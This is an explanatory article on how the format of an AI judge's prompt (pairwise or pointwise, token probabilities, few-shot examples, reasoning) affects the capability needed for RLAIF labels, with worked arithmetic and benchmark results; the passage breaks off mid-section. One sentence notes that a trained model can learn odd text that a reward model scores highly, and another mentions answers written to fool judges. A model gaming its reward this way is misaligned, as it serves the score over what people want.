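# How the judging format changes the capability an AI judge needs

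## AI feedback and the choices that make up a judging format

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one). Its first training, on very large amounts of text, teaches it to continue any passage it receives, but not to give the kind of answers people want. Developers teach it that in later stages of training. One of the best known is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of the model's answers and mark the better one, and the training then makes answers like the preferred ones more likely. RLHF typically takes tens of thousands of human comparisons, which are slow and expensive to collect.

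AI feedback, or RLAIF, replaces the human raters with a language model, called the judge. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic introduced the term RLAIF in *Constitutional AI*. They kept human labels for helpfulness and had a model decide which of two answers was less harmful, using a principle drawn at random each time from a list of sixteen. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) compared AI labels directly with human ones on summaries and two kinds of dialogue. RLAIF is now a default method in the field, according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026).

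How useful the labels are depends on how capable the judge is and how the developer poses the question, and these two factors are hard to separate.

### One post and two summaries

This example of the process is shortened and reworded from Lee and colleagues' data. Someone has adopted kittens from an agency, and the kittens had caught a parasite in its foster home. The agency had a disclaimer about vet bills, and the owner asks on Reddit whether they can get the adoption fee back. The model being trained writes two summaries of the post, which differ because its sampling is partly random. One mentions the disclaimer, and the other is shorter and leaves it out.

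The judge receives a prompt with the post, both summaries and an instruction to answer 1 or 2. Suppose it gives "1" a probability of 0.7. Judges have a position bias, meaning they tend to prefer an answer because of where it appears in the prompt, so the developer swaps the summaries and asks again. If the same summary now gets 0.5, its average is 0.6, and the pair gets a soft label of 0.6 against 0.4. A hard label would record the same preference as 1 against 0.

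The developer collects many labels (Bai and colleagues generated 182,831 for harmlessness) and uses them to train a reward model, another language model that outputs a single number for any answer. Training adjusts the reward model until the gap between its numbers for two answers fits the label, so that the gap is wide when the label strongly favors one answer and narrow when the label is close to even. The judge has no further role after this. The model being trained writes new summaries, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring text more likely. Developers often add a penalty for drifting far from the starting model, because otherwise the model can learn to write odd text that the reward model scores highly but no reader would want.

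A shorter method uses no reward model. The judge rates each new summary from 1 to 10 during training, and the rating, rescaled to run from −1 to 1, is the reward. Lee and colleagues proposed this because a reward model learns from answers that the model being trained gave early on, and fits the later ones less and less well. However, the judge has to run on every answer for as long as training lasts. Other versions change what the judge sees. *Better Language Model-Based Judging Reward Modeling through Scaling Comprehension Boundaries* (2025) describes one in which the judge compares an answer with a known correct one and returns only right or wrong. Lambert also describes rubrics, lists of criteria written for each prompt, against which the judge grades.

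### Judge accuracy

Researchers usually measure a judge by its accuracy, the share of comparisons on which it picks the same answer as a reference label, normally a human preference. If the judge's label is a probability, they first round it to a choice, so 0.6 against 0.4 counts the same as 0.99 against 0.01. Accuracy therefore ignores the judge's confidence, even though that confidence affects a reward model trained on soft labels.

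When a judge chooses between two summaries, random guessing gives 50% accuracy. Always choosing the first summary also gives 50% if the better one comes first half the time. A score near 50% can therefore mean that the judge cannot tell which summary is better, or that position bias is masking some ability to do so.

Human agreement is the other point of comparison, and Lee and colleagues put it at 73–77% on their summary data. The figures come from *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), which produced the data. Hired labelers agreed with the researchers on 77% of comparisons (±2 points), and the researchers agreed with one another on 73% (±4 points). Agreement among the researchers ranged from about 65% on the hardest pairs to about 80% on the easiest, and reached about 95% on comparisons they had discussed.

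A judge can match human labels more often than the 73–77% of the time that people agree with each other. Suppose that on every pair, 85% of people would prefer the same summary. Two random people would then agree 0.85² + 0.15² = 74.5% of the time, but a judge that always chose the majority's favorite would match a random person's label 85% of the time. The labelers show a little of this effect, since taking the majority of three raised their agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%. The judges' scores and the human agreement rates also come from different kinds of pairs. Lee and colleagues tested their judges only on summary pairs where the human rater had been highly confident, which removes many close calls. The human agreement rates include pairs at every level of confidence and leave out only those on which someone was indifferent. A judge that scores 75% on the filtered pairs is therefore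 probably slightly worse than a person who agrees with colleagues 75% of the time.

### Why anyone wants a threshold

A capability threshold is the lowest level of capability at which a model's judgments reach a stated bar on a stated task. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) uses nearly the same phrase for the level of ability that reliable judging requires. The bar might be anything clearly above 50%, the human agreement rate, or labels good enough to improve a model trained on them, and these could give very different thresholds. The threshold also depends on the task. *PentestJudge* (2025), on judging AI agents that probe computer systems for weaknesses, cites research in which judging software engineering was harder than doing it, while in mathematics a judge could be weaker than the model whose solutions it checked. Researchers mostly use a model's size, counted in parameters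 (the adjustable numbers inside it), as a proxy for capability. This is crude but workable, since larger judges tend to be more accurate.

Cost is the most obvious reason to look for a threshold. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human preference label costs about $1 or more, sometimes above $10 per prompt, while a label from a leading AI model costs less than one cent. At those prices, the harmlessness comparisons in *Constitutional AI* would cost roughly $180,000 or more from people and under $2,000 from an AI judge. With labels this cheap, saving more by using a smaller judge is often pointless for a set of labels collected once, but it matters much more when the judge runs inside the training loop. *PentestJudge* notes that a judge is most useful if it is faster and cheaper than the model it judges, but that larger models tend to judge better on subtle tasks.

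The judging format adds to the cost of AI feedback. Lee and colleagues estimated that an AI judge cost $0.06 per comparison at 2023 prices, against $0.67 for a person. The AI figure includes asking the judge twice to counter position bias, which doubles the cost, and a written explanation averaging 61 tokens each time.

Lambert points out that cheap AI labels have opened this kind of training to people who previously couldn't afford human data. Small developers who must run a judge on their own machines need to know how small it can be. The question also matters for models that judge themselves. Lee and colleagues include a setup in which the judge and the model at the start of training are the same saved copy. That setup has no larger judge, so the threshold is the point at which a model's own judgments become worth training on. In the longer term, Bai and colleagues wanted AI systems to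 help supervise other AI systems as these grow more capable. They noted that this could work only if the supervisor's ability kept pace and the supervisor stayed true to its developers' aims.

### Four choices

A developer who has picked a judge still has to decide how to ask it. Four decisions make up most of a judging format.

One is whether the judge sees one answer or two. In pairwise grading it sees both:

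```
Post: My adopted kittens caught a parasite in the agency's
foster home. The agency won't pay vet bills. Can I get the
adoption fee back?
Summary 1: Kittens came with a parasite and the agency won't
pay the vet. Can I reclaim the fee?
Summary 2: Kittens have a parasite. I want a refund.
Which summary is better, 1 or 2?
Better summary =
```

In pointwise grading it sees a single answer and a scale:

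```
Post: My adopted kittens caught a parasite in the agency's
foster home. The agency won't pay vet bills. Can I get the
adoption fee back?
Summary: Kittens came with a parasite and the agency won't
pay the vet. Can I reclaim the fee?
Rate the summary from 1 (very bad) to 10 (excellent).
Score =
```

When an AI judge scores one summary at a time, each summary gets its own prompt, and the developer compares the scores afterwards. *From Generation to Judgment*, a survey by Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024), also distinguishes formats by the number of candidates in the prompt, and adds a list-wise form for three or more. What the judge sees doesn't determine what it returns, since a judge that sees two summaries together can still give each of them a score.

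The developer must also decide how to extract the verdict, and here the prompt can stay exactly as it is. After "Better summary =" the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. A written verdict keeps only the token the model outputs, say "1". Token-probability scoring uses the numbers behind it:

```
Written verdict:       1
Token probabilities:   "1" 0.62    "2" 0.38
```

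With the pointwise prompt, the judge might write a score of 7. If it assigned probabilities of 0.3 to a score of 6, 0.5 to 7 and 0.2 to 8, the expected score, an average weighted by probability, would be 6.9. The expected score can reflect small differences between summaries that would both receive a written score of 7.

Few-shot examples are solved items that come before the one to be judged:

```
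Example
Post: My flatmate moved out and left two months' rent unpaid.
Can I keep the deposit?
Summary 1: Flatmate problems.
Summary 2: Flatmate left owing rent. Can I keep the deposit?
Better summary = 2

Now judge this one
Post: My adopted kittens caught a parasite in the agency's
foster home. The agency won't pay vet bills. Can I get the
adoption fee back?
Summary 1: Kittens came with a parasite and the agency won't
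pay the vet. Can I reclaim the fee?
Summary 2: Kittens have a parasite. I want a refund.
Better summary =
```

The example shows the judge what form the answer should take and may also show it what a good summary is. It also makes the prompt longer and adds material unrelated to kittens.

Finally, the judge can answer at once or reason first. To get reasoning, the developer changes the end of the prompt:

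```
Post: My adopted kittens caught a parasite in the agency's
foster home. The agency won't pay vet bills. Can I get the
adoption fee back?
Summary 1: Kittens came with a parasite and the agency won't
pay the vet. Can I reclaim the fee?
Summary 2: Kittens have a parasite. I want a refund.
Explain which summary is more accurate and complete.
Reasoning:
```

The judge might write that Summary 1 keeps the detail about the vet bills. In Lee and colleagues' procedure, the developer then pastes this text back into the original prompt, adds the "Better summary =" line and reads the probabilities. The verdict therefore depends partly on the judge's own text, even if that text is wrong.

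Four choices with two options each give sixteen formats, and varying the length of the instructions, the order of the summaries or the number of examples gives more. Lambert notes that developers of earlier judges could check whether the token A or the token B was more probable, but that judges now more commonly explain their reasoning before choosing.

That shift mixes two kinds of reasoning, prompted and trained. In prompted reasoning, the developer asks for an explanation from a model that has had no special training in reasoning before it answers. Bai and colleagues did this with the words "Let's think step-by-step". In trained reasoning, which vendors often call a thinking mode, the model was rewarded during training for chains of reasoning that ended in correct answers. Some developers apply this training to judging itself, and Li and colleagues list several judges that were rewarded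 for reasoning that led to the right verdict. A result about one kind need not hold for the other, because a small model with a thinking mode has had extensive training in reasoning, while one that is only prompted to explain itself has not.

### Missing ability, or the wrong question?

Suppose a small model judges a thousand pairs like the kitten summaries and scores 52%. At first glance, this suggests that the model can't tell a good summary from a bad one and is below the threshold.

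Developmental psychologists are wary of concluding that a child who fails a test lacks the ability it was meant to measure, because the question may have been confusing or had too many parts to remember. Hu and Frank (2024) apply the same argument to language models in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*. They define task demands as challenges in a test that are unrelated to the capacity of interest, and they expect these to affect the least capable models most.

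A judging prompt requires abilities other than knowing which summary is better. The judge must match "1" and "2" to the right summaries, keep track of both summaries and the post, and give its verdict in the required form. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) reports that models of up to 32 billion parameters struggle to follow the required form consistently on complex prompts. If the format calls for reasoning, the judge must also write an explanation that does not lead it to the wrong verdict.

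A small judge may fail because it lacks the ability or because the format does not bring it out. It is easier to show that the ability is present than that it is missing. If the model judges well in even one format, on fresh items and in both orders, then its failure in another format is not enough to show that it lacks the ability. A model that fails in every format tried might still succeed in another, though that may not matter to a developer who needs labels soon. Reasoning and few-shot examples complicate this because they can do more than bring out an existing ability. They give the judge more text to work from, and a model that succeeds only with that help may not have had the ability without it.

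## What each format asks of a judge, in theory

A small judge can fail in one format and succeed in another with the same parameters. Part of the difference comes from how the developer turns the model's probabilities into a verdict, which small arithmetic examples can show. The rest comes from what else the prompt requires the model to do. That is harder to determine, and some of the best evidence comes from tests of language models on tasks other than judging.

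### One answer and a scale

In pointwise grading the judge reads one summary and assigns a probability P(i) to each possible score i. On a scale from 1 to 10, the expected score is

```
s = 1·P(1) + 2·P(2) + ... + 10·P(10)
```

Lee and colleagues use this number as the reward when the judge scores summaries during training. Suppose a judge gives two summaries, A and B, the following probabilities and puts nothing on any other score:

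| | 6 | 7 | 8 | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary A | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 7.3 |
| Summary B | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 6.7 |

The judge's probabilities favor A, which has a 40% chance of an 8, compared with 10% for B. But 7 is the most likely score for both, so a developer who keeps only the most likely token records a tie every time they ask the question.

The developer could instead sample one score for each summary. The two scores then tie with probability 0.1 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 33%. B comes out ahead when A draws a 6 and B a 7 or 8, or when A draws a 7 and B an 8, which adds up to 11%. In the remaining 56% of cases A scores higher. Averaging several samples for each summary brings the result closer to the expected scores:

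| Samples per summary | A higher | Tie | B higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 33% | 11% |
| 2 | 72% | 19% | 9% |
| 4 | 85% | 9% | 6% |
| 8 | 95% | 3% | 2% |

The standard deviation here is 0.64 for a single sampled score and 0.64/√k for the average of k samples, so halving it takes four times as many samples. Reading the token probabilities gives 7.3 and 6.7 exactly, after one run per summary. Sampling is therefore mostly useful when the vendor hides the probabilities. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) reports that OpenAI removed access to arbitrary token probabilities for one of its models.

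*TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) proves that two different distributions can receive the same whole-number score but have different expected scores. It also points out that a model always gives some probability to tokens that aren't scores, so the developer has to rescale the score probabilities to sum to 1. Suppose the judge put a tenth of its probability for Summary A on such tokens, perhaps words that could start a sentence. Without rescaling, A would get 0.9 × 7.3 = 6.57 and lose to B.

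The expected score also discards information. A judge that is certain of a 7 and a judge split evenly between 6 and 8 both produce 7.0. Averaging also assumes that every step on the scale is worth the same. Suppose Summary C gets a certain 7, while Summary D gets an 8 with probability 0.6 and a 3 with probability 0.4 because the judge half suspects a factual error. D's expected score is 6.0, so C wins, yet D would win 60% of comparisons between sampled scores. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) includes a measure that doesn't depend on the size of the steps: the probability that one answer outscores the other, minus the probability of the reverse. This gives 0.56 − 0.11 = 0.45 in favor of A over B, and 0.2 in favor of D over C. Which rule is better depends on how much worse a 3 is than a 7.

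Expected scores can help a weak judge because they reflect even slight preferences. If the judge's probabilities lean slightly toward the better summary, that summary gets the higher expected score. But small systematic errors also affect the ranking. A judge with a faint preference for longer summaries would often give two summaries the same written score, but that preference can decide which one gets the higher expected score.

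### Two answers in two orders

In pairwise grading only two tokens matter, "1" and "2". The developer takes the model's raw outputs for them, z₁ and z₂, and applies a softmax, which turns them into probabilities that sum to 1:

```
P("1") = exp(z₁) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂))
```

The 0.62 and 0.38 for the kitten summaries might come from a model that gave "1" a probability of 0.31 and "2" 0.19, and split the remaining 0.5 among other tokens. If "Both" had 0.35 of that, the judge would write "Both" and the developer would have no usable written verdict, even though "1" would still be more probable than "2".

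To see what position bias does to these numbers, it helps to have a model of the comparison. In the Bradley–Terry model, which *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) describes, every item has a hidden quality. The log-odds of preferring A to B, meaning the logarithm of P(A)/P(B), equal the difference between the two qualities. Call that difference the margin, m. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)) turns log-odds back into a probability. Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, and Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OSCAR*, both represent position bias as a constant b that the judge adds for whichever answer comes first:

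```
A shown first:    P(A) = σ(m + b)
A shown second:   P(A) = σ(m − b)
```

Suppose A is slightly better, with m = 0.4, and the judge has a strong preference for the first position, with b = 1. When A comes first, it gets σ(1.4) = 0.80. When it comes second, it gets σ(−0.6) = 0.35. The judge writes "1" both times, which means A in one order and B in the other, so the written verdicts contradict each other. The average of the two probabilities is 0.58, and A wins. The same margin under other biases gives:

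| Bias b | P(A), A first | P(A), A second | Written verdicts | Average P(A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | A, A | 0.60 |
| 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.55 | A, A | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.35 | A, B | 0.58 |
| 3 | 0.97 | 0.07 | A, B | 0.52 |

A's probability is σ(m + b) when it comes first and σ(m − b) when it comes second, which leaves B with σ(b − m) in the second order. The average favors A when σ(m + b) is larger than σ(b − m). Since σ always rises with its input, this happens exactly when the margin m is above zero, however large the bias b is. The written verdicts agree across the two orders only when the margin is larger than the bias. A judge with small margins and a large bias, which is common in small models, can therefore look useless by its written verdicts and still rank most pairs correctly by its averaged probabilities.

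Developers can detect the problem from the probabilities themselves. An unbiased judge's probabilities for the first position should sum to 1 across the two orders, because each summary comes first once and their chances of being preferred sum to 1. Here they sum to 0.80 + 0.65 = 1.45. *Who can we trust?* (2026) describes this kind of violation and corrects for it before using the probabilities for ranking.

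Averaging fixes the direction of the preference, but the result is too close to even. Without position bias, the judge in the example would have given A 0.60 instead of 0.58, and the shortfall grows with the bias. Liu and colleagues show that, for answers of nearly equal quality, averaging over both orders shrinks the margin by a factor of about 1 − D², where D is how much more often the judge picks the first of two equally good answers than the second. With b = 1, the judge picks the first 73% of the time and the second 27%, so D is 0.46 and the margin of 0.4 shrinks to about 0.31. A judge that picks the first 90% of the time keeps only 36% of its margin. The smaller margin doesn't change the judge's accuracy, but it does affect a reward model trained on soft labels.

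Liu and colleagues also checked the formula on real judges. They estimated each judge's sensitivity, meaning how much a given difference in quality moves its log-odds, with and without a term for position. Accounting for position raised the estimate for 14 of the 15 judges with usable estimates. Llama-4-Scout's rose from 0.36 to 0.67. But the adjustment doesn't reveal hidden ability in every biased judge. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B picked the first answer in more than 99% of judgments when it saw the same pairs in both orders, and its estimated sensitivity was zero even after the adjustment.

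If the model holds, averaging the log-odds instead of the probabilities removes the bias completely, since (1.4 − 0.6)/2 = 0.4, the original margin. This method is fragile in practice because a probability that rounds to 0 or 1 has infinite log-odds. The more common correction is to average the probabilities over both orders. *Efficient LLM Comparative Assessment* (2024) proposes a correction that needs only one call per pair, which estimates the bias from the judge's average probability for the first position over many pairs and subtracts it from each call's result.

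These two corrections depend on different assumptions. Correcting with a single value of b works only if b is roughly the same for every pair. Cai and colleagues cite evidence that sensitivity to order varies with the judge, the task and the difficulty of the comparison, so a single value will be wrong for many pairs. Averaging over both orders allows b to differ between pairs, as long as it is the same in both orders of any one pair. It fails when the benefit of coming first depends on which summary is there. Suppose A gains 0.5 from the first position and B, which is longer and pushes A further down the prompt, gains 1.5. Then A gets σ(0.9) = 0.71 when first and σ(−1.1) = 0.25 when second. The average is 0.48, so B wins even though A is better. Two measurements can't separate the quality margin from two different boosts, so half the difference between the boosts ends up in the estimated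 margin and can't be distinguished from a difference in quality.

### One rationale out of many

A judge that reasons first could write many different rationales for the same pair. Its overall probability for a verdict is an average over all of them, weighted by how likely each one is:

```
P(verdict) = sum over rationales r of  P(r) · P(verdict | r)
```

Suppose that when the judge compares the kitten summaries, 70% of the time it writes about the missing vet bills and then gives Summary 1 a probability of 0.95. The other 30% of the time, it praises the shorter summary for getting to the point and then gives Summary 1 a probability of 0.10. The overall probability is 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.695. The developer normally asks for a single rationale, so they see either 0.95 or 0.10 instead, and the judge looks confident either way.

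Wang, Zhang and Choi call this effect sharpening, in which the model commits to one line of reasoning and loses its initial uncertainty. They measured narrower verdict distributions with reasoning than without it. Sharpening also removes most of the benefit of token-probability scoring, because once nearly all the probability is on one verdict, the probabilities add almost no information to the written verdict.

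Whether this hurts depends on how often the rationales are right. Without reasoning, a judge might give a probability of 0.6 to the better summary on 70 pairs out of 100, and to the worse one on the other 30. Picking the summary with the higher probability gives 70% accuracy. If the judge instead writes one rationale before each verdict and follows it, and the rationales only reflect its initial lean, it will argue for its favorite 60% of the time and for the other summary 40% of the time. Its expected accuracy is then 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 54%, close to chance, even though its initial probabilities are as accurate as before.

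A more capable judge might use the rationale to list the facts in the post, check which of them each summary keeps, and reach the right conclusion on 90 pairs out of 100. Accuracy then rises from 70% to 90% because the judge corrects some pairs on which its initial lean was wrong. In this example, reasoning helps when the rationales are right more than 70% of the time, the accuracy of the lean they replace. This is the theoretical reason to expect reasoning to help large judges and hurt small ones. It isn't a proof, since a small judge with a very poor initial lean has little accuracy to lose.

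Lee and colleagues also tried sampling several rationales and averaging the resulting probabilities, which recovers some of the lost information. With the 70/30 split above, one rationale favors the right summary 70% of the time, and an average over five favors it 84% of the time. But the judge has to write five explanations for every verdict, and averaging makes a judge that is usually wrong even less accurate. If only 40% of the rationales favor the right summary, the average of five favors it just 32% of the time.

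Developers often avoid random rationales by taking the most likely token at each step, as Lee and colleagues did in their main experiments. This gives the same explanation on every run, but not necessarily a typical one. Suppose the judge has seven good explanations of why Summary 1 is better, each with a probability of 0.1, and one wrong explanation, a stock phrase about brevity, with a probability of 0.3. The most likely single rationale is the wrong one, although the good ones have a combined probability of 0.7.

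Reasoning also complicates the correction for position bias. The judge writes a separate rationale for each order, and the two may focus on different things. If the judge writes about vet bills in one order and brevity in the other, Summary 1 would get 0.95 in the first and 0.10 in the second, for an average of 0.525. The developer would probably read the difference as position bias, but it could come entirely from chance in which rationale the judge wrote.

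The same equation applies to trained reasoning. Training shifts probability toward good rationales, so committing to a single rationale is less risky. Prompting alone does not guarantee this shift.

### Abilities the test did not mean to measure

The examples so far hold the judge's preference fixed and show how much of it each format preserves. A harder prompt can also weaken the preference itself, and the idea of task demands applies to this effect.

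Hu and Levy tested whether asking a language model about a sentence reveals what the model knows about it. They compared two methods. In the direct method, they measured the probability the model gives to "Every child has studied" and to "Every child have studied", and counted the model as correct if the grammatical sentence was more probable. In the other, they put both sentences in a prompt, asked which was better English, and compared the probabilities of the answers "1" and "2". They tested six models, ranging from an 80-million-parameter version of Google's Flan-T5 to OpenAI's text-davinci-003, on four tasks: predicting a word, choosing the more plausible of two words, judging one sentence, and comparing two.

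The direct method was at least as accurate as the prompts, with a few exceptions among both the Flan-T5 and the OpenAI models. The two methods also agreed less as the prompts became less like ordinary next-word prediction. Hu and Levy concluded that a model's failure to answer a question about language doesn't show that it lacks the knowledge. The linguist Roni Katzir had argued the opposite, that a language model's errors directly reflect its competence, since extra time or resources wouldn't help it. Hu and Levy replied that a model's sentence probabilities may contain information that the model can't access when prompted for it.

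Hu and Frank tested whether weaker models lose more when a task is given in a harder form, which Hu and Levy had not done. They gave 13 openly available models, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters and no fine-tuning, the same problems in an easier and a harder form. For number patterns and trick questions, they compared the probabilities of fixed answers in the easier form and had the model write its own answer in the harder one. For word prediction and grammar, they contrasted direct probabilities with prompts, as Hu and Levy had.

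Hu and Frank measured the gap between the two forms in log-odds, except for word prediction, where they used the difference in log probability. In log-odds, a fall from 95% to 90% is nearly as large as a fall from 70% to 50%, so a small model that loses more percentage points doesn't necessarily show a bigger gap. The gap generally shrank as models grew, and this was statistically significant in three of the four areas, though only narrowly for grammar (p = 0.046). It was not significant on the trick questions, where larger models tended to give the intuitive wrong answer. The Pythia models, which had far less training data, showed little change with size. Hu and Frank also tested a single 7-billion-parameter model at ten stages of training, on number patterns and word prediction, and its ability showed up earlier in training with the easier method.

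Neither paper tested judges, and their results apply to judging less directly than they seem to. Hu and Levy's direct method measures the probability of the sentence itself. A developer who reads the probabilities of "1" and "2" after a judging prompt is doing what Hu and Levy did in the harder condition. The equivalent of the direct method would be to compare the probabilities the judge assigns to the text of each summary. That might work for grammar, but a fluent summary that invents a detail could easily be more probable than an accurate one. Hu and Frank's contrast between choosing and writing an answer is closer to the choice between token probabilities and written verdicts. But their models had to write out sequences of digits or solutions to problems, whereas a judge without reasoning only has to write a single token.

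Their models also had no training in following instructions. Most current judges have had a lot, so a question like "Which summary is better?" should be less of an obstacle for them. Still, if the pattern carries over, every extra requirement in a judging prompt should reduce the performance of small judges more than that of large ones. Hu and Levy mention that reasoning and few-shot examples can correct a model's errors, but they tested neither, and Hu and Frank leave both to later work.

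### Comparing and scoring

The task-demand argument doesn't settle whether small judges should see one summary or two. Comparing seems easier than scoring, because a judge that sees both summaries doesn't need a scale. A judge that gives the kitten summary a 7 needs a standard for what a 7 is, and it has to apply the same standard when it scores the other summary in a separate prompt. A judge that sees both may also notice more, since the missing vet bills stand out when the other summary mentions them.

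Hu and Levy's results offer some support for this. Every model that performed above chance was less accurate when asked whether a single sentence was good English than when shown a pair and asked which sentence was better. But the two tests were also scored differently. In the one-sentence test, a model had to give "Yes" a higher probability than "No" for the good sentence and a lower one for the bad sentence. A model that gave "Yes" 0.9 for the good sentence and 0.7 for the bad one would get only one of the two right, even though it had ranked them correctly. Comparing the two "Yes" probabilities, the way a developer compares expected scores, might have narrowed the gap in accuracy.

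However, a comparison also requires the judge to keep two texts apart and ignore their order. Wang, Zhang and Choi argue that pairwise judging needs a more powerful judge because only a capable model can make good use of the extra context. They also cite findings that comparisons make judges more sensitive to superficial features such as length and tone, while single scores are easier to manipulate with answers written to fool the judge.

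In a simple model, which format is more accurate depends on the size of the judge's errors in each. Suppose one summary is better than another by 0.5 points, and the judge's errors follow a bell curve. In pointwise grading, the judge makes a separate error on each summary, with a standard deviation of s, so the difference between the two scores has an error with a standard deviation of √2 × s, or about 1.41s. Any error common to both scores, such as grading every summary of the post too harshly, cancels out. In pairwise grading, the judge makes a single error in estimating the difference, with a standard deviation of t. Pairwise grading is more accurate if t is less than 1.41s.

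| | s | t | Pointwise accuracy | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large judge | 0.5 | 0.4 | 76% | 89% |
| Small judge | 1.0 | 2.0 | 64% | 60% |

The values of s and t are invented, but they show how the better format can change with the judge's size. If handling two texts adds only a little error, as it does for the large judge here, comparing is much more accurate. Both formats cause the small judge substantial error, but a second text adds more than the lack of a reference point does.

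In an intermediate format, the judge sees both summaries and scores each one. Wang, Zhang and Choi suggest that writing the scores works as a short piece of reasoning before the comparison. The judge gives the second score after writing the first, so the second depends on the first, just as a verdict depends on a rationale. To get the full distribution, the developer would have to insert every possible first score and read the probabilities for the second, which on a nine-point scale means nine continuations instead of one. Wang, Zhang and Choi instead fix the first score at its most likely value, which takes less compute but drops the judge's uncertainty about the first summary.

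## Benchmark tests of pairwise against pointwise grading

In the simple model of judging errors, pairwise grading is more accurate when handling a second text adds less error than lacking a reference point does. Researchers can test this by having the same models grade the same answers both ways. If comparing is the easier task, small judges should gain the most from it. They gained a lot in an early test, but results in later tests were mixed or negative, with the largest losses among the weakest judges.

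### An early advantage for comparison

Liusie, Manakul and Gales (2023), in *LLM Comparative Assessment*, tested four sizes of Google's Flan-T5 and two of Meta's Llama 2, from 220 million to 13 billion parameters. One of their datasets, SummEval, has 100 passages with 16 machine-written summaries each, and human ratings of every summary for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. In the pointwise format, the model gave each summary a score from 1 to 10. In the pairwise format, it compared each pair of summaries of a passage in both orders, and the share of comparisons a summary won determined its rank. They measured each format's rank correlation with the human ratings, where 100 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

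Even Flan-T5 3B, the best model overall at written scoring, reached correlations of only 4 to 20, and the two models with under a billion parameters stayed near zero. When the models compared summaries instead, most of those with at least 3 billion parameters reached correlations of 30 to 50, and the 770-million-parameter model reached moderate ones. Flan-T5 3B's comparisons were competitive with written scores from ChatGPT, a model about a hundred times its size. Liusie and colleagues concluded that scoring is probably an ability that only larger models have. They also mention concurrent work by Qin and others (2023), who used pairwise rankings to retrieve documents.

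This is an early result with models that are now old, and the two formats differed in more than the number of summaries in the prompt. The model sampled each score from its probabilities, while the comparisons used the token probabilities directly. Each summary also received only one score but took part in 30 comparisons. If a judge got each comparison right 60% of the time, independently of the others, ranking 16 summaries by their wins would put the best above the worst about 94% of the time. Real judges repeat many of their errors, so the true benefit is smaller. Still, a high correlation after 30 comparisons doesn't mean that the judge is good at single comparisons.

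Liusie and colleagues also tried a stronger pointwise method called G-Eval, which uses detailed instructions and expected scores. It raised Llama 2 13B's correlation for coherence from 10 to 53 and Flan-T5 11B's for relevance from 6 to 36. Much of the larger models' apparent inability to score therefore came from the prompt and the random sampling of scores. The smallest model gained almost nothing, with correlations of 8 or less on all four qualities. Pairwise comparison still did better than G-Eval in most settings.

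### Ties from constant scores

A pointwise judge can also fail by giving every answer the same score. In *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech*, Alali, Ocampo and Ceolin (2026) had 12 open models, ranging from 7 billion to 141 billion parameters, grade human-written replies to hateful messages. Experts had already scored the replies for relevance, coherence, aggressiveness and suitability. Each model scored the replies one at a time and also compared pairs of replies to the same message, choosing A, B or a tie. To compare the two formats, Alali and colleagues converted each model's scores into verdicts, with the better score winning and equal scores counting as a tie. They derived the reference verdicts from the experts' scores in the same way.

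They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

```
kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)
```

A judge that gives every reply a 1 turns every pair into a tie. The experts' coherence scores tied on 224 of 450 pairs, so this judge would agree with them 49.8% of the time. It would do equally well without reading the replies, so chance agreement is also 49.8% and kappa is 0.

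Four of the models behaved like this almost all the time. Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 22B, Command R 7B and Command R+ 104B gave every reply a 1 in 47 of their 48 combinations of prompt and quality. The effect is visible in the results for coherence, with no examples in the prompt:

| Judge | Kappa, direct comparison | Kappa, from scores |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.159 | 0.216 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.192 | 0.305 |
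| Mistral 7B | 0.167 | −0.025 |
| Command R 7B | 0.185 | 0 (constant) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.078 | 0 (constant) |
| Mistral 22B | 0.017 | 0 (constant) |
| OLMo 2 32B | 0.214 | 0.284 |
| Mixtral 8×7B (47B) | 0.207 | 0.305 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.181 | 0.000 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.245 | 0.353 |
| Command R+ 104B | 0.205 | 0 (constant) |
| Mixtral 8×22B (141B) | 0.226 | 0.245 |

Six judges did better by comparing and six by scoring, and the split doesn't follow model size. Comparison was better for three of the five smallest models, but also for two of the four largest. Whether a model varied its scores matters more. Of the seven that clearly did, six agreed with the experts more when scoring than when comparing. The difference was statistically significant for Qwen 2.5 72B. Alali and colleagues found no significant difference between the formats across all prompts and qualities (p = 0.073), or on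 pairs of replies to different messages (p = 0.188).

Command R+ 104B gave every reply the same coherence score, yet its comparisons agreed with the experts about as well as those of most other large models. A developer who saw only the scores would wrongly conclude that the model can't tell a coherent reply from an incoherent one. Its expected scores might have distinguished the replies, but the test kept only the written scores.

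The test may also favor pointwise scoring a little. The reference verdicts come from experts who scored replies one at a time on a coarse scale, so about half the pairs are ties. A pointwise judge using the same scale produces ties for the same reason, while a pairwise judge has to decide how close two replies must be to count as tied. Alali and colleagues note that their results might not hold for experts who compare replies directly.

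### Answers written to look better

The choice of test items can also reverse the result. Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024), in *The Comparative Trap*, used two benchmarks. MT-Bench has ordinary model answers, with 1,131 human judgments in their version. LLMBar-Adversarial has 319 pairs in which one answer follows the instruction and the other looks impressive but doesn't. They tested five judges in both formats, and these are the accuracies of four of them:

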